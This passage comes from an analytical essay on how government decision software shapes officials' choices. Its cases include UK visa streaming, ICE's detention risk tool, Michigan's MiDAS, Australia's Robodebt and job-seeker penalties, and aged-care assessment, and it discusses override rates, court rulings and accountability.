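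If the office then uses refusals to update the ratings, the error can sustain itself. This was a real danger because the Home Office's internal guidance listed previous refusals and the share of visas issued among the "building blocks" of streaming, though Bolt did not measure the effect. The gap in the Croydon table is probably too wide to come from extra checks alone. But we can't tell how much of the gap those checks explain, because nobody gave a random sample of Green applications the same scrutiny as Red ones.

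There is good evidence that officers did not simply refuse applications rated Red. Croydon officers granted nearly half of the Red visitor applications. In the same two months, they granted 72% of Red settlement applications but only 63% of Amber ones, the opposite of what one would expect if they were following the colours. In 2019 Croydon staff said they were granting 55% of Red visitor applications from African applicants, and Bolt watched an officer grant two linked Red applications after examining the evidence.

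He was less sure about Green, where the equivalent figure for African applicants was 99.5%. Like an override rate, that figure alone can't show whether officers were still assessing these applications. Wrongly granted visas are also less likely to come to light, since the recipients won't appeal.

### Who had to justify a decision

The Home Office's system of checks made it easier for officers to follow the colour rating than to go against it. In 2017 managers concentrated on Green refusals and Red approvals, the decisions that went against the rating. Croydon produced more than 3,600 of these in two months and had only five managers to review them. By the time of the later inspection, an officer needed a manager's approval to issue a visa to a Red applicant, or to refuse a Green one unless further checks or adverse information had given grounds for refusal. Decisions that matched the rating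 did not need this approval.

The official guidance was inconsistent. It warned managers not to set expectations for how many visas to issue in each category, because that might cause unconscious bias. But under the rules for reviewing decisions, Green cases "should normally fall to be issued" and refusals should be minimal.

Extra scrutiny of unusual decisions is defensible, since an officer who refuses an apparently simple application may well have made a mistake. But managers who mostly check disagreements will learn little about how often officers agree with a wrong rating. The colour could also take the place of an explanation. When inspectors disputed decisions in the files they sampled, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. Inspectors also found that too many files lacked the documents officers had relied on. Croydon managers said the daily benchmark left no time for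 photocopying.

The Home Office rejected Bolt's main criticism in 2017. It replied that an officer assessed every application against the immigration rules, whatever its colour rating, and that a new system introduced that April included random daily checks, which would cover some approved Green cases. Such checks would be a good remedy for the gap if offices carried them out properly. But at the later inspection Bolt found that managers were allowed to do "light touch" reviews when they were short of staff. Staff at all four offices he visited had some concerns that officers relied too much on the tool and were losing the skill of assessing risk.

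### Why the Home Office replaced the colours

The tool's use of nationality was the hardest part to defend. UK equality law let ministers authorise a list of nationalities for extra scrutiny, and the tool used that list as one of its criteria. In February 2020 the Home Office (2020) accepted Bolt's recommendation to explain the tool publicly in as much detail as possible, but then declined to release anything further about its methods and data. It argued that applicants could use the details to manipulate the system and that publishing the list would damage relations with other countries. Applicants could therefore receive extra scrutiny partly because of their nationality without being able to find out.

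The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, sought a judicial review of the tool. Before the hearing, the home secretary, Priti Patel, agreed to stop using it in August 2020 while the department redesigned the process. In a letter quoted by ITPro, she promised to consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality". The legal challenge achieved more than the inspector had in two years of exchanges with the department, but no court ruled on whether the ratings were lawful.

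The replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, sorts applications by their likely complexity. ICIBI, the inspectorate, examined it in *An inspection of visit visa operations*. The Home Office welcomed the findings that it was generally accurate and that the ethical problems of the old tool had been "designed out". The department has since applied the approach more widely. Its student visa guidance, *Complexity application routing solution*, has two outcomes, complex and non-complex, and in April 2025 the department began using the same method for family reunion.

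"Complex" is a better label than "high risk" because it marks a file as needing work without suggesting that the applicant is dishonest. But if an officer has only a few minutes for a non-complex file, they can still miss what the sorting missed.

### IPIC and the effort of disagreeing

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), does make recommendations. Immigration staff use it to find cases that may be ready for a next step, such as enforcement action against adults or children. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that the department was using it for removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

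The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, that business rules include or exclude cases according to set conditions, managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and IPIC lists the remaining cases in order. The tool recommends an action for each case, which a member of staff accepts or rejects. It therefore influences officials both by determining which cases they look at first and by suggesting what to do about them.

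According to an article published by EIN, an immigration-law information service, officials have to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons when they reject a recommendation, but don't have to explain accepting one. The article relies on the Guardian's reporting on the department's training documents, which the campaign group Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests.

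Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say their clients' records show that officials sometimes accept the recommendations of the Home Office's tool without giving reasons. They also say that staff use the tool in cases of people held in immigration detention. Privacy International found that officials have more time to reverse a rejection of a recommendation than an acceptance. This is odd, because someone facing removal has more to lose from a mistaken acceptance. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, but that is consistent with this evidence, since officials without targets still have a backlog to clear.

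The extra effort matters most when an official is unsure. If rejecting a recommendation takes five minutes longer than accepting it, an official who doubts twelve recommendations in a day needs an extra hour to reject them all. She may reject the clearest mistakes and accept the others. Privacy International calls this rubber-stamping, but the available documents don't show how often it happens, or even what share of recommendations officials accept.

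The damage to accountability is easier to establish. When an official accepts a recommendation and the department starts to remove someone from the country, the file may contain only the recommendation and a record of the official's click. The person's lawyer then can't tell whether the official considered the person's health or family. Data-protection law has its own tests for whether such a click counts as human involvement.

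On 18 August 2025, Privacy International sent the regulator a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second tool that the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the regulator could ban the department from using the algorithms unlawfully. The group had already won a complaint about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

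## Immigration detention in the United States: removing an option from the recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to advise its officers whether to detain someone who may be deported. As with IPIC in Britain, staff have to give reasons only when they reject the software's advice. In June 2017 ICE stopped the software from ever recommending release. Officers kept their legal power to release people, but to use it they now had to reject the software's advice in most cases.

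### How the tool reaches a recommendation

The software is called the Risk Classification Assessment. ICE piloted it in 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013, for roughly 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs how it works from more than 1,700 pages of internal rules, training material and memos. Reformers had hoped the software would reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond.

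The officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness, and the software checks whether the law requires detention. It then calculates a score for danger to the public, mainly from criminal records, and a score for flight risk. In the first version, the flight risk score came mostly from an interview about matters such as family, address and earlier immigration violations. Each score is low, medium or high, and the combination determines the recommendation. The original tool had four possible outputs: release, detention with the option of release on bond, detention without bond, or no advice, which left the decision to a supervisor.

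The officer notes whether she agrees with the recommendation and explains any disagreement. A supervisor then makes the final decision and has to justify in writing any departure from the recommendation. When the tool leaves the decision to him, he does not need to justify either outcome. His screen shows the risk levels, but he does not have to look at the facts behind them.

### How overrides changed the tool

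In February 2013, supervisors overrode 25% of recommendations. Many of these overrides made the outcome harsher. In about 30% of cases involving drink or drug driving, for example, supervisors changed detention with bond to detention without bond, and some field offices never offered bond to this group.

ICE responded by changing the tool. In January 2014 headquarters told field offices that new scores would match the offices' actual decisions more closely and reduce the need for overrides. ICE raised the score for a conviction in the past five years for possessing a drug other than marijuana from two points to four, and lowered the upper limit for "low" danger from four points to three. Someone with only that conviction therefore moved from low to medium danger. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based such changes on supervisors' habits, not on evidence that people rated as low risk had gone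 on to commit crimes. ICE also gave more weight to family ties, which favoured release.

In February 2015 ICE rewrote the flight score to fit the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and nine were enough for a "high" flight risk. A history of absconding no longer counted. ICE also removed bond from the possible recommendations. The table shows how many of the nine combinations of danger and flight risk led to each recommendation, for people who had no special vulnerability and whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

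| Recommendation | 2012 to January 2014 | January 2014 to February 2015 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supervisor decides | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detain, bond possible | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Detain without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. With the version ICE used in the year after the 2012 election, officers objected in writing in 33% of cases the tool rated a low security risk and 18% of those it rated high. With the version used from May 2015, these shares fell to 20% and 2%. Koulish and Calvo take the gap between low-risk and high-risk cases as a sign that officers wanted tougher outcomes. They also found that the overall objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring had not changed.

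ICE had edited the tool to agree with its staff, so the long-term fall in objections could have happened even if officers had not become more deferential to the tool or changed their minds about anyone. Changes in an override rate are therefore hard to interpret unless the agency also publishes every change to the software.

### How the 2017 change became public

ICE removed the release recommendation on 5 June 2017, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it a year later. An ICE spokesman confirmed the removal and said staff could still override the tool, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool To Make Sure It Can Always Keep* (2018). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which ICE is part, said it wanted to align ICE's processes with President Trump's executive order calling for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk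 assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

So the change was deliberate and had a stated reason, and ICE could have reversed it with another update. Of the four warning signs of erosion, the missing public record is the clearest. It is also unclear which official approved the change. ICE had explained the 2014 scores in a memo to its field offices, but outsiders struggled to get even that explanation. When Evans, Koulish and colleagues asked for the risk formula in 2014, the department replied that it had no such records. They sued, and the parties signed a settlement the day before Trump took office in January 2017. The documents they received contained no evidence for the choice of risk factors.

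After the Reuters report, the civil liberties group NYCLU requested records about the 2017 change and later sued for them. The data from that lawsuit became the main evidence in a second one.

### The New York case

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, people detained by ICE's New York office argued that the office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost no one. Their expert, David Hausman, compared decisions before and after the software change. The table gives his figures, as reported in the court's opinion.

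| New York decisions | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people released without bond | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Low-risk people offered bond | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Everyone released without bond | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Everyone offered bond | 1,719 of 13,532 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |

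"Low-risk" here means low in both flight risk and danger. The share of this group who were released or offered bond fell from 47% to 4%, and the share released without bond fell from 40% to 3%. Comparing 47% with 3% would be misleading, because only the first figure includes bond. Both drops are very large, but they concern a small group in one field office.

ICE denied having such a policy. It argued that a supervisor made the final decision in each case after using the tool, which left decisions "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". It also said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending criminal charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings after release.

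The federal judge in *Velesaca v. Decker*, Hellerstein (2020), rejected this defence. ICE had not shown that the people it arrested changed sharply around 2017, and the record showed that it was arresting more people with no criminal background. Both sides accepted that the law required an individual decision about each person. Hellerstein concluded that the plaintiffs could probably prove that a no-release policy existed, and that ICE could not lawfully introduce one without public notice and comment. On 31 March 2020 he ordered the New York office not to apply stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The order was preliminary, so he made no final finding on whether the policy existed.

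Hellerstein inferred the policy from the pattern of results, so he did not have to establish what any individual officer was thinking. This helps with the accountability problem, since each file could have contained a lawful-looking decision by a named supervisor. But the order covered the office's practices and did not mention the software. In December 2020, NYCLU (2020) told the court that ICE was still using the tool as modified in June 2017, and that ICE's witness could not name any substantive change made to comply with the order.

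A person ICE detains under this part of the law can ask an immigration judge for release, but the wait is itself a serious harm. ICE arrested one of the plaintiffs, Abraham Uzategui, on 18 February 2020. He first appeared before an immigration judge two weeks later and had until 9 April to prepare a request for bond. According to Evans and Koulish, immigration judges reviewing these decisions do not see the tool's result, and neither do the detained people or their lawyers.

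### What the software did and what the policy did

The New York figures can't show how much of the fall the software caused. The Trump administration was also pressing for more detention, and the office may have changed its practice regardless of what the software recommended. Some of the fall also came before June 2017. Hellerstein noted that ICE released about 40% of all New York arrestees in 2013 and 2014, well above the average for the whole period up to that month.

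Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, later tried to isolate the software's effect by comparing ICE's decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017, when the software changed overnight. A general shift towards detention should show up gradually, or when the administration announced it. The share of people released, with or without bond, dropped from around 10% to around 5% at that date. This is much better evidence of the software's effect than a comparison of several years before and after, though it could still mislead if ICE gave its staff other new instructions at the same time.

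Besides removing the option to recommend release, the update changed the flight scores and cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so that it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman could not measure how much the new scores contributed. The loss of referrals may have mattered a lot. Evans and Koulish report that in early 2013 the tool recommended release for only 0.8% of people, yet supervisors released 10%. Most of those releases must have come from cases where the tool left the decision to a supervisor or recommended something other than release.

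News reports overstated the effect of the change when they credited it with tripling detentions, because the number of people in detention also depends on how many people ICE arrests. Evans and Koulish apply the tripling only to people with no criminal history. The halving that Hausman found is a more cautious estimate of the software update's effect.

### What an officer loses when release is off the list

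Hausman found that before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. This large-scale selective adherence explains how ICE could halve releases by removing advice that its officers mostly ignored. Some officers had followed the release recommendations, and when the tool recommended detention for the same people instead, hardly any officers objected.

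Suppose an officer interviews a man with a settled family, a job and no criminal record. In 2016 the tool might have recommended release. She could have agreed without explanation, and a colleague who wanted to detain him would have had to justify it in writing. After June 2017 the tool would probably have recommended detention, so she, instead of her colleague, would have had to write a justification, and her supervisor would have been more likely to overrule her than before. The law gave her the same discretion in both years, but release had become harder, and she may also have considered it less often because the tool no longer recommended it.

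Removing the option to recommend release also changed the records. Before the change, when an official detained a low-risk person against a release recommendation, the file showed an override and the reason for it. Afterwards, the same decision looked like agreement with the tool.

Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, stress that ICE officers resisted attempts to limit detention and gradually weakened the tool by overriding its recommendations, whereas Hausman stresses that managers used the tool to change officers' decisions. The two accounts fit different years. Up to 2016 headquarters repeatedly adjusted the tool to suit its staff, and in 2017 the adjusted tool changed what staff decided. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, gradually returned to their old habits after a law required them to consider risk scores. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have followed the tool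 more closely because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence. They probably also followed it because it was now pushing them in a direction many of them already favoured.

### Human review as a reason for lighter rules in 2026

The argument that a person always decides now affects how DHS regulates its newer AI tools. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo requiring federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI systems, including an impact assessment, staff training and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these safeguards. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

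DHS has said that several of its tools do not meet this definition, even though the memo presumes that such tools are high-impact. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the department's reason is that staff do not fully rely on the output when they decide or act. One example is a border surveillance tower that detects people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents. DHS says the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect".

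There is a reasonable case for this position, because the memo's rules depend on how an agency uses a tool's output. A tool that only shows agents where to look should not automatically face the same rules as one that determines whom they detain. If the tower misidentifies a cow as a person, the agent who arrives will see the error.

Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people can't review an output without being influenced by it. She also argues that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Her second point is stronger, because in the experiments described earlier, people sometimes resisted advice. The wording of DHS's argument, as Froude reports it, is also a problem, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision even if nobody relies on it fully.

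ICE's detention tool shows that software can affect decisions even when a human signs off on them. A supervisor reviewed the recommendation both before and after June 2017, yet releases fell by about half when the software changed. This does not prove that the border towers or any other DHS tool has a similar effect. The department could find out by checking, for each tool, whether staff decisions change when an update changes what staff see.

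## Benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia: discretion that software left out

After June 2017, an ICE officer could still release someone by rejecting the software's advice. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia built systems that left out that step. Once certain facts were on file, the software imposed a debt or a penalty, and nobody had to decide whether the person deserved it. For one Australian system, Parliament had specifically told officials to consider that question.

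### How Michigan automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software determined who qualified for unemployment benefit and who had obtained it by fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Until 7 August 2015, it made many fraud findings without human involvement, some in cases dating back to 2007 (dates from Government Technology).

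Someone who receives too much in benefits because she misunderstood a form has to repay the excess, but she has committed fraud only if she meant to mislead the agency. An official can ask her what happened. MiDAS instead sent an automated questionnaire and recorded fraud if no answer arrived in time.

This assumed that people had received the questions. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Teddy Broe, who had claimed benefits in 2013, told the agency in April 2015 that its earlier messages had never reached him. By then he faced more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. State auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud, so those people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

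Replying did not always help. In December 2014 the agency told another claimant, Grant Bauserman, that he owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. That September it accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had not misled anyone.

The sums were large because state law set penalties of 400% (Associated Press, 2017). A person accused of fraudulently obtaining $2,000 could face a demand for $10,000.

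### What the error rates show

The best-known figure for MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the state's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state later reviewed all the cases from those years in which a person had not appealed a fraud penalty. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the cases that the computer settled alone from those it passed to an investigator.

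| Review | Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is accurate for the first batch, but 85% is the better figure for all fully automated findings. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 findings altogether, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million.

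These percentages count wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of overpayment. According to the state, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. If so, the software was often right that people owed money but wrong about their intent, and judging intent was the part of the decision that most needed an official.

The 44% figure matters more to agencies that keep a person in the process. Investigators took part in all 22,589 of those cases, and the agency still withdrew almost 10,000 findings. The investigators may have deferred to the software, but a report from midway through the review, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests another cause. In 72% of the reversals by then, the agency had averaged a person's wages over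 a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who followed the averaging rule would have confirmed a false accusation however carefully she read the file.

We can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate, either. The agency did not refer cases to them at random, so the evidence in those cases may have been stronger from the start. The agency's other decisions were not obviously much sounder. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the decisions they reviewed, though people presumably appeal the weakest ones.

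### Who answered for MiDAS

The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan moved the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, to "special projects" in January 2017. The official above her apologised later that month. In February the agency settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that recorded the practices it had adopted since August 2015 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

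Compensation took much longer. Bauserman, Broe and a third claimant sued the agency, and in 2017 an appeals court dismissed their case as filed too late. The state's Supreme Court revived Bauserman's and Broe's claims in 2019. In July 2022 it ruled that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights and they have no other adequate remedy. The four-to-three decision made it possible for about 40,000 workers to seek damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

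The majority held that the state can be liable for what its agents do, whether or not they were following official policy. Claimants therefore did not have to identify the official or programmer who had harmed them, a problem that also arose in the Spanish compensation case. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts can sometimes allow damages, but thought this case did not meet it.

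The court decided that the claimants could sue, but it did not decide whether their allegations were true. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024. Shared equally among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each.

Dale (2023), the agency's director, wrote a letter to the state's auditor that traced many of the agency's problems to "a technology system" with a 93% error rate and described the system's $78 million replacement. The software was bad, but officials had chosen to let it issue fraud findings that nobody checked.

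### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a national scale. A scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with the annual income on their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so where the agency had no fortnightly figures, the software spread the annual income evenly across fortnights.

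In a simplified example with invented figures, a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she has no income, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The software averages her annual income of A$19,500 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$750 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$300 each fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, that produces a debt of A$3,900, although she owes nothing.

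Before Robodebt, an official who noticed a mismatch normally sought payslips, often from the employer, and worked out the earnings for each fortnight before claiming a debt. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the calculation, sometimes years later. The Royal Commission into the scheme concluded that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

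The courts held the government as a whole to account. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that one debt based on averaging was invalid, and in 2021 it approved a class-action settlement. The Royal Commission also examined individuals. Its July 2023 report criticised former ministers and senior officials by name, and included a sealed chapter referring individuals for possible further action.

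Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that two of the officials engaged in "serious corrupt conduct". Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Mark Withnell misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 by telling its staff that the scheme would not involve averaging, when he knew that averaging would be central to it. It also concludes that Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving her department's 2014 legal advice out of a reply.

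The commission referred neither of them for prosecution. Both had made important admissions, but a criminal court can't use what they told the commission, and the other evidence would probably not have proved an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The rule against using such admissions may have made it easier to get an explanation, but it also made punishment less likely.

Wilson's case shows a weakness in any forum that relies on officials for its facts. The Ombudsman was asking about Robodebt more than two years before the court's declaration. We can't know whether a full answer would have ended the scheme sooner.

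### A new discretion that never reached the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. For most job seekers, a contracted employment-services company sets the tasks and records failures as demerits. After five demerits, the benefits agency, Services Australia, judges whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If it decides she is, she enters a "penalty zone". There, her first failure without a reasonable excuse costs her a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the agency cancels her payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

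Until April 2022 the law stated that the agency "must" impose these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". An official at Services Australia now had to consider whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancelling her payment was an appropriate response. In explaining the bill, the government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

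The software did not change, and still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. Officials therefore had more discretion in law but no more choice in practice. The Ombudsman found that they did not consider the second question. An override rate would have been meaningless here, because the system gave officials no recommendation to reject. Nobody had decided that benefit officials should lack this choice, whereas in aged-care assessment Australia later chose to withdraw assessors' power to override the software.

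The mistake began in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which prepared the bill and thought the new wording would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew about the automatic cancellations, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR answered that the bill was not meant to change any process, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Neither agency's quality checks caught the error, because both agencies assumed that the automatic step was lawful.

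Outside lawyers working on something else noticed the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft of it in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. It made no announcement at the time and did not tell the Ombudsman until November. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted soon after receiving the draft, and wrote that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

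The two agencies had made 985 unlawful decisions about 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people were 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the same employment services. After the July pause, another 45 people automatically lost their payments under a related rule that DEWR did not suspend until September.

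### Repairing the system and restarting it

In August 2025 DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report. Its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) adds that all reductions and cancellations for missed obligations were on hold until the department could show that its process complied with the law.

DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion properly. Its reviewers therefore had to work out, up to three years later, what an official would have decided if one had considered the question. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended compensation 651 times, which suggests that the missing step would have changed the result for about two-thirds of the 964 people. The estimate is rough because the reviewers knew that the original decisions were unlawful, but it gives good reason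 to doubt that the second question was a formality.

By the same date, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records to correct the government's own mistake. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR said it accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

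On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two parts of the framework. It can again suspend payments to people who refuse work, and cancel payments to people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. The reconnection rule is the one that affected the 45 people after the first pause. In one year before DEWR suspended it, the rule led to more than 80,000 cancellations, according to The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. The centre and other groups object that DEWR has not shown how it will prevent more unlawful decisions. DEWR says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training, as Brookes (2026) reports in *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*. People Matters (2026) expects the penalties for persistent failures, which include the cancellations that the Ombudsman found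 unlawful, to return in the first quarter of 2027.

### Whether control works like a ratchet

Benefit systems like these both help people and police them. Dedyaev argues that ordinary politics pushes them towards control, because an agency can count the money it saves and the fraud it detects within a budget year, while the crises that help has prevented are much harder to count. Dedyaev calls this an "institutional ratchet", because only a court, a new law or a scandal can push the system back. On this account, the most important choice is whether the state or the person who needs the benefit bears the consequences of a false alarm.

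To test the idea, Dedyaev scored six American systems at two or three points in each system's history, on features such as human oversight and the quality of appeals. The table summarises the results.

| System | What Dedyaev found |
|---|---|
| New York, unemployment fraud detection | An emergency tool became permanent, and appeals got worse |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Control increased, and lawsuits later reversed part of the change |
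| Illinois, assignment to Medicaid health plans | The system spread to about 80% of recipients and became more firmly fixed in law |
| Allegheny County, child-protection screening | The balance stayed the same through nine years of outside pressure |
| Washington State, support for people leaving foster care | The legislature strengthened support in 2018 and 2022 |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness prevention | Control did not increase in four years |

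Only three of the six cases clearly moved towards control. Dedyaev chose each case for its role in the argument, so the study can't show that such a shift is common. Dedyaev acknowledges that one researcher did all the scoring, and that the documents used are most plentiful where there has been a public fight.

New York offers the best evidence for the political mechanism. Its labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. Illinois fits less well because its officials did not rely mainly on punitive figures, so Dedyaev limits this part of the argument to systems that impose sanctions.

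The evidence that reversal is difficult comes almost entirely from MiDAS, and the dates weaken it. Dedyaev writes that reversal took nine years, but the agency stopped its fully automated fraud findings 22 months after launch, before any of the settlements and rulings that Dedyaev lists. Local reporters were already covering the false accusations, so outside pressure may well have contributed to that decision. Compensation took until 2024. It is also doubtful that MiDAS drifted at all, since it made fraud findings without human involvement from the start. Dedyaev also describes MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, although it dates from 2013. This error weakens the paper's attempt to rule out crisis as an explanation.

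The Los Angeles programme uses data from several agencies to predict who may become homeless, and offers them help. If a prediction is wrong, someone may get help she did not need. Pressure for results was high, because California had spent $24 billion on homelessness in five years while the number of homeless people rose. Dedyaev gives four reasons why the programme did not become more controlling: it can't impose penalties, people exercise judgement before a decision is made, no legal entitlement depends on the model, and outsiders evaluate it continuously.

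The lack of penalties probably matters most. The programme can only offer help and would need a new purpose before it could punish anyone, so it may differ from MiDAS more because of its purpose than because of how its designers handled error. Some mistakes still harm individuals rather than the state. Someone the model overlooks may lose her home without learning that a prediction affected her chance of help. Early assessments suggest that the programme substantially reduced homelessness, but the main experimental results were still unpublished when Dedyaev wrote.

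Going back to deciding without an algorithm can also be easy. Kentucky's judges returned to their old bail habits without a lawsuit or a scandal, because the law had left them free to depart from the score and they still knew how to set bail without it. Going back is likely to be harder where an agency no longer has the staff or procedures to make the decision.

The Australian case fits this narrower version of the ratchet. DEWR's secretary stopped the cancellations in July 2024, seven months before the Ombudsman announced an investigation. Resuming them lawfully has been much harder. The government has set aside A$44 million, largely for "human decision-makers", according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). According to Shepparton News, the current secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the work needed more substantial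 changes to IT, procedures and staff training. If DEWR keeps to its timetable, officials will have waited almost five years for the choice that Parliament gave them in April 2022.

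## Aged-care assessment in Australia: how the power to override was withdrawn

Since 1 November 2025, the Australian government has barred aged-care assessment staff from overriding the software's result on how much ongoing help an older person gets at home. The software still has an override function, whereas in the job-seeker scheme the law gave officials a choice that the software left out. Polish clerks and Spanish police officers could change a result, though they rarely did, but aged-care assessors have to accept this one even if they are sure it is wrong.

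The software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), determines a person's funding under Support at Home, the national programme of care for older people in their own homes. The programme began on the same day under a new Aged Care Act. The steps by which staff lost the override are unusually easy to date because the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has since released internal papers under freedom of information law.

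### How an interview becomes a funding level

Organisations contracted by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing carry out the assessments. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for one, with an average wait of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The assessor records why the person wants help, what support they already have, and their health and everyday abilities, according to the department's *My Aged Care* user guide. Where relevant, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests.

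An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, according to papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). The first identifies what the person can do for herself, the second assesses how well her current help meets her needs, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and support. The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reports that the algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing home support. It can also direct her to the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme or find her ineligible for ongoing help. A separate algorithm sets her priority for Support at Home.

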